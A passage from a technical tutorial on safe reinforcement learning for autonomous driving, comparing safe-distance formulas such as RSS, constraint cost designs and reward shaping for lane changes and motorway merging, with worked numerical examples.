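safe distance = vρ + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

The first term is the distance that the ego vehicle covers before it starts to brake, the second is its braking distance, and the third is the braking distance of the car ahead. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 6 m/s² for both cars, the ego vehicle at 30 m/s behind a car at 25 m/s needs a gap of 30 + 75 − 52 = 53 metres, but it has only 30. If the front car braked that hard, the ego vehicle would hit it 3 seconds later at a closing speed of 11 m/s, even though the time to collision before braking was 6 seconds, which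 looks comfortable.

| Ego speed | Speed of car ahead | Gap | Time to collision | Headway | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 30 m | 6 s | 1 s | 53 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 10 m | infinite | 0.33 s | 30 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 60 m | infinite | 2 s | 30 m |
| 30 m/s | 22 m/s (opening example) | 60 m | 7.5 s | 2 s | 65 m |
| 30 m/s | 0 | 60 m | 2 s | 2 s | 105 m |

The last three rows have the same gap and the same headway, but only the first of them has enough room.

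The formula compares only where the two cars would stop, which is not enough if the ego vehicle has the better brakes. If it can brake at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at only 3 m/s², the ego vehicle stops after 86 metres and the other car after 104, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the ego vehicle would gain almost 13 metres on the other car before their speeds matched. Yan and colleagues treat this case separately in their safe-distance rules.

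The best-known version of safe distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They start from the observation that no car can be absolutely safe, since a car with others on every side can't stop them from driving into it. Human drivers cope by making reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do, and the law asks them to take reasonable care on that basis. RSS turns those assumptions into numbers. For one car behind another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

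d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during its reaction time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the most the front car will brake. The extra terms allow for a rear car that is speeding up at the moment the front car brakes.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is below d_min, and the rear car must then respond. It may accelerate by at most a during the reaction time, and after that it must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as the front car never brakes harder than B or drives backwards. The car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration, which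 keeps the amount of computation low.

All of this depends on the parameters. The table uses the first state above, 30 m/s behind 25 m/s, with a = 2 m/s².

| Reaction time | Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | d_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 77 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 120 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | no limit | 116 m |

In the last row, the rear car has to treat the car ahead as stationary. More cautious assumptions fail less often, but they make the car drive more defensively, and in heavy traffic it may find no gap large enough. The three researchers want regulation to set the values because the values effectively define what drivers may expect of one another.

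Fixed values also fit some roads badly. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that safe following distances on an icy hill and on flat, dry pavement differ so much that nobody would want to use a car that applied a single worst-case value. If the rear car could brake at only 2 m/s² on ice while the front car braked at 8 m/s² on a dry patch, the simpler formula would require 216 metres instead of 53. The paper proposes dividing driving conditions into small, strictly bounded regions and proving safety in each. A CMDP cost could vary with these regions only if the state included the condition of the road.

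Using RSS as a cost changes its meaning slightly. RSS permits a car to be in a dangerous situation, such as after another driver cuts in, as long as it responds properly. A cost of 1 for every decision with a gap below d_min would penalize the ego vehicle for the cut-in and then for each decision it needed to restore the gap, even if it responded exactly as RSS prescribes.

### The gap behind in a lane change

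If the ego vehicle in the opening example moves left at 30 m/s, the third driver becomes its follower, 40 metres behind at 33 m/s. Her time to collision would be 40/3, or about 13 seconds, and her headway 1.2 seconds. If she took 1 second to react and both cars braked at 6 m/s², she would need a gap of 49 metres to avoid a collision, so moving left now would leave her about 9 metres short.

This calculation uses the reaction time of the driver behind, which the ego vehicle cannot observe. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react, she needs 65 metres. Engineers may reasonably assume that an automated car reacts faster than a person when it follows another vehicle, but they have to assume a human reaction time when it pulls in front of somebody. A cost that uses only the gap ahead would ignore the driver behind and assign no cost to the lane change in the example, because the left lane is clear ahead.

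Yan and colleagues check four gaps during a lane change, ahead and behind in both lanes. The ego vehicle earns a reward equal to its speed divided by its desired speed if every gap is safe, and nothing otherwise. Because the check includes the car behind in the lane the ego vehicle is leaving, moving out of a tailgater's way earns nothing while that gap stays short, even though their table of permitted actions allows the manoeuvre.

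RSS also uses a sideways distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) states that a situation is dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short. Two cars driving side by side in neighbouring lanes are therefore not in danger if they are far enough apart sideways, even though the lengthwise gap between them is zero. During a lane change, if the lengthwise distance is already too short, the danger begins when the ego vehicle gets too close sideways, and a cost based on this rule would start then.

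### A composite cost for merging

On a motorway ramp, the ego vehicle can also lose its safety margin by running out of road. Li and colleagues therefore define the cost for merging as c = c_a + c_r + c_u, where c_a is for collisions, c_r is for risky behaviour, and c_u is for decisions they class as unexpected.

The risky-behaviour part depends on a short forecast of where the ego vehicle and its neighbours will be. It applies when the ego vehicle is about to reach the end of the ramp without merging, when it is about to collide with another vehicle, or when another vehicle occupies its target lane. The lane counts as occupied if any vehicle is within 5 metres of the ego vehicle along the road and its speed is within 1.5 m/s of the ego vehicle's.

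The speed condition makes more sense as a measure of whether the ego vehicle is stuck than of whether a lane change is safe. A car directly alongside counts as occupying the lane if it is 1 m/s faster than the ego vehicle, but not if it is 4 m/s faster, although turning into either would cause a crash. A car that is 4 m/s faster passes from 5 metres behind to 5 metres ahead in 2.5 seconds, and the lane is free again. A car that is 1 m/s faster needs 10 seconds, by which time the ego vehicle may have used up its 70-metre merge zone. The forecast collision has to cover the danger from the faster car.

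Neither condition extends far behind the car. The third car in the opening example, 40 metres behind and 3 m/s faster, would not count as occupying the lane, and a short forecast would probably not include a collision with it. A policy could pull out in front of such a car and force it to brake hard without incurring any cost.

### An energy function as a safety index

Fischer and colleagues, who combine a learned policy with model predictive control, take their cost from control theory. An energy function, or safety index, gives every state a number φ that is positive if the state is unsafe and negative if it is safe. Theirs is

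φ = (σ + d_min)ⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ,

where d is the distance to the other vehicle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes (negative when the cars are closing), and σ, n and k are numbers that the designer tunes.

With illustrative values of d_min = 8 metres, σ = 2 metres, n = 1 and k = 3 seconds, a state is safe if the distance is more than 10 metres plus 3 seconds times the closing speed. For a car closing at 5 m/s from 30 metres, φ is 10 − 30 + 15 = −5, so the state is safe. At 8 m/s from the same distance, φ is +4, so the state is unsafe. For two cars at equal speeds with a 10-metre gap, φ is 0, whereas time to collision is infinite. But the index leaves out the ego vehicle's speed. With a 12-metre gap between cars at matching speeds, φ is −2 both at 30 m/s and in a traffic jam, while the safe-distance formula requires 30 metres at 30 m/s.

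The cost depends on how φ changes from one decision to the next:

c = max{ φ(next) − max[φ(now) − η, 0], −0.1 }.

If the present state is safe, the next one should be safe too. If it is unsafe, φ should fall by at least a small amount η. Suppose another driver cuts in and φ jumps from −20 to 4, giving the ego vehicle a cost of 4 at that step. If the ego vehicle then drops back quickly enough, each following decision has a cost of −0.1, even while φ is positive. This is closer to the RSS idea of a proper response than a fixed cost for every unsafe step would be.

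The negative cost is a credit for safe driving, and the floor of −0.1 keeps it small. Without the floor, a car 60 metres behind another would earn a credit of 50 at every decision, and a policy could meet any limit by staying far from other cars, which is the excessive caution that Fischer and colleagues want to avoid. Even with the floor, the credit accumulates, so that before discounting, 40 uneventful decisions cancel out the cost of the cut-in above.

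For vehicles in different lanes, the index uses zero for the lengthwise part of ḋ. Otherwise it would treat overtaking a slower car in the next lane as an imminent crash. Using zero also means that the index leaves out the speed of a car approaching from behind in the target lane until the ego vehicle is in that lane.

### Margins that widen with uncertainty

These measures all treat their input positions and speeds as exact, even when they are forecasts. Hu and colleagues make the required margin depend on how reliable the forecast is. They train several neural networks to predict the next state and its cost. Each network also estimates how much the outcome varies by chance, and the disagreement between networks indicates how little the training data covers the situation. They combine the two into one measure of uncertainty, which they scale up when nearby vehicles travel at very different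 speeds from the ego vehicle.

The method then subtracts an amount from each predicted gap before the policy learns from it. The amount grows with the prediction's uncertainty and with a factor between 0 and 1 that another network learns. It also includes a random draw, so it varies between predictions. A predicted gap of 20 metres might become 19.5 metres where the networks agree and 16 metres where they disagree, so the policy has to leave more real space in the second case to get the same adjusted gap.

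Hu and colleagues also include uncertainty in the constraint. Their basic cost is 1 for a collision and 1 for running a red light. They define risk as 0.9 times the predicted cost plus 0.1 times the uncertainty, both scaled from 0 to 1, and limit its expected value to 0.5. The predicted cost can therefore be as high as 0.56 when the forecast is certain, but only 0.44 when it is as uncertain as possible. Uncertainty alone can never exceed the limit, because it adds at most 0.1.

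Across the simulated traffic scenarios in SUMO, the method's average collision rate was 4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for soft actor-critic with an ordinary cost constraint. On the longest route, which ends with a highway, the rates were 6 and 18 per cent. The two methods also predict other drivers differently, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from wider margins. Networks trained on the same data can also make similar errors, in which case the margin stays narrow when it should widen.

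### Double counting, cutoffs and mixed units

Adding a margin cost to a collision cost can count the same event more than once. In Li and colleagues' sum, a forecast collision adds to c_r and the collision itself adds to c_a. A crash forecast at two earlier decisions is counted three times, while a crash the forecast missed is counted once. This pushes the policy to avoid predictable crashes more than sudden ones, although both do the same damage.

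An event can also count in both the cost and the reward. In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), leaving the lane adds 1 to the cost and subtracts 5 from the reward. Hu and colleagues subtract the collision cost from their reward and also constrain the predicted cost. Li and colleagues keep a safety term in the reward in addition to their constraint. This overlap may help a policy learn, but it makes it hard to tell whether the cost limit or the reward determines how carefully the policy drives.

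Yes-or-no cutoffs cause a different problem because they treat all violations alike. If the cost is 1 whenever the time to collision is below 2 seconds, then 1.9 seconds and 0.1 seconds cost the same, although at a closing speed of 8 m/s the gaps are about 15 metres and 80 centimetres. Three decisions at 1.9 seconds cost three times as much as one at 0.1 seconds, so a policy can lower its total cost by replacing a long, mild approach with a short, drastic one. At 2.1 seconds the cost is zero, so a policy rewarded for speed will tend to settle just above the cutoff.

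A graded cost avoids the jump. For example, 1 minus half the time to collision in seconds, with a minimum of 0, gives 0.05 at 1.9 seconds and 0.95 at 0.1 seconds. But a designer who uses this cost is treating 19 mild approaches as equal to one that nearly ends in a crash. Squaring the cost would raise that number to 361, and the CMDP formalism doesn't determine which is right.

The sum also has no clear unit. If it combines collisions, forecast collisions and occupied lanes, its limit can't be read as a crash rate, unlike a limit on the expected number of collisions alone. The safety index of Fischer and colleagues has this problem within a single formula, because with n = 2 it adds square metres to a speed, and k has to convert between the two units.

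A CMDP can have several constraints, so separate limits would avoid mixing different units in one cost. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* partly does this. Its cost counts only collisions and lane departures, while a second constraint requires the next five states to stay within a feasible region defined by rules on speed, time to collision and heading. The designer then has to set two conditions instead of one, but can still read the limit on the cost as a number of incidents per drive.

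### How well lost margin predicts crashes

A limit on lost safety margin protects people only if policies that keep their margins also crash less often. Li and colleagues report both the average cost and the collision rate for several policies in the 400-drive tests described above.

| Policy | Cost, dense traffic | Collision rate | Cost, medium traffic | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithm, no constraint | 0.44 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
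| With a cost limit | 0.23 | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| With a cost limit and an action shield | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Full method | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| PPO (another standard algorithm), no constraint | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.018 |

In dense traffic, the cost limit and the action shield (a check that replaces actions predicted to be unsafe) together cut the average cost from 0.44 to 0.02, a factor of 22. The collision rate stayed at 0.010, or about four crashes each time. A test this small could easily miss a halving of the true collision rate, but it is very unlikely that the rate fell by a factor of 22, because equal counts of four would then occur less than once in a thousand times. In medium traffic, PPO had about an eighth of the basic algorithm's cost but more crashes, about seven compared with three.

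The shield probably explains this. It uses a forecast of the ego vehicle's motion to reject risky actions, and the cost for risky behaviour also relies on forecasts, so rejecting those actions removes most of the cost. Crashes that the forecast fails to anticipate still happen, but they were never a large part of the cost.

Fischer and colleagues trained on their safety index but counted actual collisions and road exits as failures in testing, which is a fairer test of the index. By the end of training, the policy with the index failed less than half as often as the same algorithm without it. Over 1,000 test drives, it failed in 31 per cent of drives in light traffic and 54 per cent in dense traffic. Combining the policy with model predictive control reduced these rates to about 22 and 35 per cent. The index was clearly informative about crashes, but training on it fell far short of preventing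 them. Fischer and colleagues also do not prove that a car obeying the index can only reach states that are actually safe, which is one of the conditions for a valid index.

Both studies took place in simulators. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that on real roads, near-accidents probably don't track accidents in rare and difficult situations, which are the ones that matter most. For example, impatient merging might cause most of the near misses on a road, while a stationary lorry at night causes the deaths. They make this argument against measuring safety by disengagements, when a human safety driver has to take over. Companies have used disengagements in place of crashes because they happen more often.

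Traffic researchers try to estimate the link between near misses and crashes with extreme value theory, which models the tail of a distribution. Suppose 100 encounters in 10,000 had a margin below 1 second and 10 had one below half a second. If the count kept falling tenfold with each half second, one encounter would reach a margin of zero, which is a crash. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies such models to sensor data from Waymo's automated cars, and *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) also starts from near misses. Extreme value estimates assume that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses in the data.

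Training a policy on a margin cost can undermine that assumption. A policy that learned from this cost to keep its time to collision above 2 seconds would produce few values just below 2 seconds, whatever its crash rate. A tail fitted to human drivers, who have no such cutoff, would then give the wrong crash rate for the policy, and engineers would need crash data from the policy itself to measure the error.

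## Designing the reward for speed, progress and comfort

Once a separate cost covers safety, the reward only has to rank the policies that meet the cost limit. The designer still has to decide how much a slow journey matters, how much reaching the exit is worth and how many lane changes a passenger should put up with, but no longer has to express how bad a crash is. Mistakes in the reward are easy to miss, because a policy can stay under its cost limit and still drive in a way the designer didn't want.

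### Two rewards for speed

In their SUMO study, Kalweit and colleagues reward the ego vehicle for driving close to a desired speed:

r = 1 − |v − v_des| / v_des.

With a desired speed of 30 m/s, the ego vehicle earns a reward of 1 at 30 m/s and 0.73 at 22 m/s, its speed behind the slower car in the opening example. The absolute value also penalizes speeding, so the vehicle earns 0.9 at 33 m/s.

Li and colleagues reward the ego vehicle for keeping up with traffic. It earns 0.1 if its speed is within a fraction κ of the average traffic speed, and loses 0.5 otherwise. The table compares the two rewards for traffic that averages 22 m/s, with κ = 0.1 as an illustration.

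| Ego speed | Relative gap to a desired 30 m/s | Band around 22 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 33 m/s | 0.90 | −0.5 |
| 30 m/s | 1.00 | −0.5 |
| 24 m/s | 0.80 | +0.1 |
| 22 m/s | 0.73 | +0.1 |
| 19 m/s | 0.63 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The ego vehicle gets more reward by overtaking under the first reward, but under the second it gets the most by staying behind the slower car, even if the left lane is empty for a kilometre. Both policies could meet the same cost limit. Matching the speed of traffic makes sense on a ramp, where a large speed difference makes merging harder, but an engineer who reused the band on the open highway would train the car to follow slower vehicles instead of overtaking them.

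The band also gives a learning program little feedback on which changes in speed are useful. A car that speeds up from 5 to 10 m/s still loses 0.5 at each decision, and its reward doesn't improve until it reaches 19.8 m/s by chance. The SUMO reward instead increases immediately with every extra metre per second.

But if a drive ends after a fixed distance, the SUMO reward favours faster driving only through discounting. Suppose the road is 1.2 km long and the car decides every two seconds. At 30 m/s it makes 20 decisions and earns 1 at each, while at 15 m/s it makes 40 and earns 0.5 at each, so both drives total 20 before discounting. Driving faster raises the reward per decision but cuts the number of decisions by the same factor. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 18.2 for the faster drive and 16.6 for the slower one. The problem disappears if every drive lasts the same time or the road has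 no end.

### When a crash pays better than a wait

In the merging study, the car makes two decisions per second, so in ten seconds outside the speed band it loses 20 × 0.5 = 10 points without discounting, or about 9 at γ = 0.99. A collision ends the drive, so these losses stop. A car stuck at low speed therefore gets a higher total by crashing, unless the collision penalty plus any bonus it gives up is larger than the losses it avoids.

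Whether this happens depends on the other two parts of the reward, for safety and for reaching the goal. Li and colleagues describe both as constants but don't give their values. *Adaptive Constraint Regulation for Human Preference-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning of On-Ramp Merging* (2026), which uses the same speed reward and much the same method, does. The ego vehicle earns 0.05 at each decision with a time to collision of at least 2.5 seconds and loses 1 otherwise. It also earns 5 for merging and 10 for reaching the goal. The reward has no separate penalty for a collision, so a sudden crash lowers the total reward little more than a single close approach does.

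The scores in the next table include only the terms for waiting, the crash and the two bonuses, without discounting. A slow but safe decision scores 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45.

| What the ego vehicle does | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at once | −1 − 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Waits 10 s, merges and reaches the goal | 20 × (−0.45) + 15 | +6 |
| Waits 20 s, merges and reaches the goal | 40 × (−0.45) + 15 | −3 |
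| Waits 10 s and then crashes anyway | 20 × (−0.45) − 1.5 | −10.5 |

The bonuses make a short wait worthwhile, but a wait of more than about 18 seconds scores worse than crashing immediately, even if the merge then succeeds. A 10-second wait with an even chance of success also scores worse, averaging (6 − 10.5)/2 = −2.25. A typical merge takes 12 seconds in total, so a trained policy should seldom face such a choice. Early in training, though, the policy rarely reaches the goal, so its experience contains the losses from waiting but very few of the bonuses.

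The cost limit restrains this incentive but does not remove it. A collision adds 2 to the cost in the 2026 version, and the cost limits range from 0 to 0.1. If only collisions added to the cost, a limit of 0.1 would allow a collision in 5 per cent of drives, and the reward would favour having those collisions on the drives with the longest waits.

The cost contains a similar incentive. Each decision at which another car occupies the target lane adds 0.3. With a decision every half second, a car that spends 3.5 seconds alongside another adds 2.1 over seven decisions, slightly more than if it had collided at the start. The values were meant to make a collision weigh the most, and at any single decision it does. It can still add less to the total because it happens once and ends the drive, while the cost of an occupied lane recurs at each decision.

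One remedy is to avoid negative rewards. The SUMO reward can be negative only if the car exceeds twice its desired speed, so below that speed the ego vehicle cannot increase its total reward by ending a drive early. Another remedy is to set the collision penalty above the largest discounted loss that the vehicle could incur by continuing to drive. For a loss of 0.5 per decision at γ = 0.99, that total is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. However, Kalweit and colleagues point out that large penalties increase the variance of the reward and can make neural network training unstable.

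### The price of a lane change

Neither speed reward includes comfort. Studies of lane-change decisions usually measure it by the number of lane changes, since a separate controller determines how smooth each one is. Fischer, Eyberg and colleagues, in *Sampling-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Safety Constraints*, use

r = v / v_max − p × (1 if the car changes lane, 0 otherwise),

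where v_max is 24 m/s and p is the price of a lane change. They use two values of p in different experiments. At p = 0.01, a lane change costs as much as driving 0.24 m/s slower for one decision, so almost any gain in speed justifies it. At p = 1, it costs a whole decision at top speed. A car that gains 2 m/s by moving over earns an extra 0.083 per decision and needs 12 decisions to recover the price.

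The default merging reward in highway-env, the simulator that Li and colleagues used, falls between these two values. The Farama Foundation lists a penalty of 0.05 for a lane change, a reward of 0.2 for high speed and a penalty of 1 for a collision. The lane-change penalty is a quarter of the reward for one decision at high speed, and the collision penalty equals that of 20 lane changes.

The penalty for a lane change is hard to choose because a passenger has no opinion on whether it should be 0.01 or 1. Kalweit and colleagues instead treat comfort as a limit of two lane changes over the next five decisions, which span ten seconds. They also try a version that permits an optional lane change only if the car is expected to gain more than 0.25 m/s over the same period. The two versions led to equivalent driving. Anyone can judge whether two lane changes in ten seconds are too many, and that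 limit keeps its meaning if the engineer later rescales the speed reward. However, the limit puts no penalty on the lane changes it permits, so a policy will make two of them for even a tiny gain in speed.

Turning a rule into a penalty in the reward can also change its content. German law requires drivers to keep right, and Kalweit and colleagues write this as a constraint that applies when the car has at least ten seconds of free road ahead, both in its own lane and in the lane to its right. In the weighted reward they use for comparison, the penalty is the lane number, counted from 0 on the right. A car in the third lane that is lawfully overtaking a line of lorries therefore receives twice the second-lane penalty at every decision until it moves back.

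### Two meanings of reward shaping

Kalweit and colleagues call this kind of weighted sum "reward shaping". The designer adds penalties to the speed reward to change which policy is best. In the other common usage, shaping adds rewards that make learning faster and should leave the best policy unchanged.

Extra rewards meant to guide learning often encourage the wrong behaviour. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) recounts how a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start. A bonus of 5 for merging carries the same risk if the simulator gives it at every merge, because a car could collect it repeatedly by leaving the lane and coming back.

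Ng, Harada and Russell avoid this with potential-based shaping. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Suppose that Φ is 0 on the ramp, 5 on the main road and 0 once the drive has ended, with γ = 0.99. Merging then earns 4.95, each further decision on the main road costs 0.05, and returning to the ramp costs 5. Leaving and merging again loses slightly more than it brings in.

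The reason appears when these extra rewards are added up over a drive of T decisions:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_T₋₁
= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]
= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears twice, with a plus sign when the car enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a drive that never ends, the first term shrinks to 0 if the potentials are bounded.

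The car cannot influence its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's total by the same amount, which is −Φ(s₀) for a fixed start and the average of −Φ(s₀) for random starts. In the merging example Φ(s₀) is 0, so the extra rewards sum to zero on every drive. Shaping still gives the car earlier feedback, because it receives 4.95 at the merge and the later shaping rewards cancel this out.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy in ordinary Markov decision processes, and the result also holds under a cost limit. Shaping the reward does not change the costs, so the same policies meet the limit. It shifts the expected reward of each policy by the same constant, so the best policy within the limit remains the best. This also holds for policies that choose actions at random.

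If the potential stays at 5 when a car crashes on the main road, instead of dropping to zero, the term γᵀ × 5 remains in the sum. The car then keeps a reward for merging that should have been cancelled, and the sooner it crashes after merging, the larger that reward is, because it is discounted less.

### Shaping the cost

Collision costs are rare and come late, so a designer may want to add earlier signals of danger in the same way. The designer can add γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to the cost of each step, where Ψ(s) is a rough measure of how dangerous state s is. As before, the added terms cancel except for −Ψ(s₀), so a policy's expected total cost changes from C to C − Ψ(s₀).

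The shift matters here because the algorithm compares the total cost with a fixed limit. Requiring C − Ψ(s₀) ≤ d is the same as requiring C ≤ d + Ψ(s₀). With a limit of 0.01 and a starting potential of 0.04, the policy can have a true expected cost as high as 0.05, five times what the engineer intended. With a starting potential of −0.04, the true cost would have to be −0.03 or less, which is impossible if costs are never negative.

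The engineer can correct this by lowering the limit to d − Ψ(s₀), or by setting the starting potential to 0. For random starts, the correction uses the average potential over those starts, so the engineer has to update it if later training uses denser traffic, where the typical starting state is more dangerous. If the cost has its own discount factor, the shaping term must use that factor.

This mistake would not show up in a program that subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, because the shift adds the same amount to every policy's score and leaves their ranking unchanged. An engineer who moves a shaped cost from such a program into a constrained one could therefore loosen the limit without noticing.

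### Checking a reward before training

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) proposed eight checks that a designer can make on a reward without training anything. They applied the checks to published rewards for automated driving and found flaws in nearly all of those rewards. The last column below shows the results of these checks for the merging reward, using the values from the 2026 paper.

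| Check | What it looks for | The merging reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | hints about how to drive that can change the best policy | the 5 points for merging are not potential-based |
| Preference order | drives that people and the reward would rank differently | crashing at once beats a successful merge after 20 slow seconds |
| Risk tolerance | the crash rate at which driving scores no better than staying parked | about 93 per cent |
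| Loopholes | ways to collect reward without doing the task | repeated merges, if each one pays |
| Missing attributes | things people care about that no term covers | comfort |
| Redundant attributes | several terms for one thing | both bonuses pay for a successful merge |
| Trial and error | values adjusted until training went well | the costs, at least, come from trials in simulation |
| Incomplete description | details that others would need to judge the reward | the 2025 paper gives no values for safety and the goal |

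The 93 per cent figure comes from comparing three outcomes. A good 12-second merge earns 0.15 points for each of its 24 decisions plus the bonuses, for a total of 18.6. An immediate crash scores −1.5, and staying parked outside the simulation scores 0. If the car crashes with probability p, its average score is 18.6(1 − p) − 1.5p, which reaches 0 at p = 0.925. Under this reward alone, driving therefore scores better on average than staying parked even if the car crashes in nine merges out of ten.

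Knox and colleagues compare such break-even points with the crash rates of human drivers, which immediately reveals an implausible penalty. In a CMDP, the cost limit sets the acceptable crash rate, so a reward that fails the third check is less harmful. The limit does not protect against a missing attribute or a loophole that incurs no safety cost.

Rewards with obvious flaws have still produced reasonable driving in simulation. This can happen because training rarely finds the best policy for a reward. But if good driving depends on the algorithm failing to find a loophole in the reward, a better algorithm can make the driving worse. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied a related danger in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that designers who adjust a reward by trial and error can overfit it to the algorithm they are using, so it may work poorly with another.

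### Reward machines for tasks with stages

A reward that depends only on the present state and action cannot give a bonus for the first merge but not the second, because the car may be in the same position both times. A reward machine adds the missing memory. It has a small set of internal states, a rule for moving between them and a rule for the reward at each move. At every decision, the machine receives a list of facts that are currently true, such as "the car is on the main road".

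A reward machine for merging would need only three internal states: not yet merged, merged and finished. Moving from the first to the second gives a reward of 5, moving from the second to the third gives 10, and no transition leads back. If the car returns to the ramp, the machine stays in "merged", so merging again brings no reward. The learning program must include the machine's state in its input. Otherwise the same driving situation could bring different rewards depending on a state the program can't see, and the Markov assumption would fail.

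The lane-change rule of Yan and colleagues, which pays nothing unless all four gaps are safe, belongs to a reward machine with four states:

| | Required gaps are safe | A required gap is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane (gap ahead only) | speed divided by desired speed | 0 |
| Changing lane (all four gaps) | speed divided by desired speed | 0 |

The machine separates the rules for staying in a lane from the rules for changing lanes, which a single formula would tend to mix. For example, a car close behind in the next lane does not reduce the reward while the ego vehicle stays in its lane, but it cancels the reward as soon as the ego vehicle starts to move over. The same machine also works for ramps and roads with more lanes, after mapping functions convert each into a two-lane problem.

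The four states, however, depend only on the present positions, speeds and target lane, not on how the car got there. This machine therefore uses none of the memory that distinguishes reward machines from ordinary rewards, and a table of four cases would give the same rewards. It does let an engineer read each rule separately. The method would be more useful for exits with several stages, such as preparing, moving over and leaving.

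The desired speed is normally the speed limit, but it becomes the speed of the car ahead when that car is near and any of the four gaps is unsafe. Suppose the car ahead is doing 22 m/s, the gap to it is still safe, and a car in the next lane is too close for a lane change. An ego vehicle at 25 m/s then receives a reward of 25/22 = 1.14, more than the 1 it would receive at the speed limit on an empty road. As written, the formula gives a higher reward for closing in on a slower car, until the gap becomes unsafe and the reward drops to 0. The absolute value in the SUMO reward would prevent this, because speeds above the desired one would lower the reward.

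Zero is also the lowest reward in this scheme, so a car that could no longer restore its gaps would lose nothing further by crashing, unless the program adds a collision penalty.

### Inferring the reward from driving

An engineer can try to estimate the penalty for a lane change from how people drive instead of choosing it by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain recorded driving. Fischer and colleagues use it in their lane-change study for a car under known safety constraints.

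The constraints matter because a driver's choices depend on both what she wants and what the traffic allows. Suppose she would like to move left at 10 per cent of her decisions, but other cars block the move half the time, so the recording contains lane changes at only 5 per cent of decisions. A program that inferred her reward from the recording without accounting for the blocked moves would overestimate her dislike of changing lane. A car trained on that reward would stay behind slow lorries even when the lane beside it was clear.

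Fischer and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of speed and lane changes, with two unknown weights. They also assume that a drive's probability grows exponentially with its total reward, but is zero if the drive includes an action the safety rules forbid. The program first guesses the weights and trains a policy with them. If this policy changes lanes more often than the recorded driver, the program lowers the weight on lane changes and trains again. It stops when the policy's average speed and share of decisions with a lane change match the recorded driver's.

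Their "driver" was a policy trained in SUMO with a lane-change price of 1, from which they took 20,000 recordings of five decisions each. They could therefore compare the result with a known reward, which would be impossible with human drivers. They tested three algorithms:

| Policy | Average speed | Decisions with a lane change | Difference in lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | 15.29 m/s | 5.7% | |
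| Maximum entropy, no reweighting | 15.34 m/s | 5.9% | +3% |
| Relative entropy | 15.52 m/s | 11.0% | +93% |
| Guided cost learning | 14.70 m/s | 4.0% | −30% |

The last two algorithms save training time by reweighting sampled drives, giving more weight to drives with a high reward or a low probability under the sampling policy. In light traffic, a car drives fast and has many permitted actions, so each drive earns a high reward and is improbable. In dense traffic, each drive earns a lower reward and is more probable. The weights therefore make light traffic count for far more than it should, and the learned rewards suit roads that the driver rarely met. All three algorithms came within 4 per cent of the right average speed, so checking only speed would not have revealed the problem.

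The test was easier than working with real drivers in one respect, because the program was given the exact actions the driver had ruled out. A real driver who never follows closely in a recording might be obeying a strict rule or might only have a mild preference for comfort, and the recording can't show which. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) instead infer the safety constraint from human preferences, arguing that such constraints can be subjective and hard to write down. Both methods still require someone to decide first what belongs in the reward and what belongs in the constraint.

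### Keeping safety in the reward as well

The merging studies include safety in both the constraints and the reward. *Adaptive Constraint Regulation for Human Preference-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning of On-Ramp Merging* presents its safety requirements as constraints instead of reward terms, but its reward also subtracts 1 whenever the time to collision falls below 2.5 seconds.

There is a reasonable case for including a safety term in the reward as well as limiting the safety cost. The term separates two policies that both meet the limit when one keeps more distance from other vehicles. It also gives feedback at every decision from the start of training, while the algorithm is still adjusting the weight on the cost.

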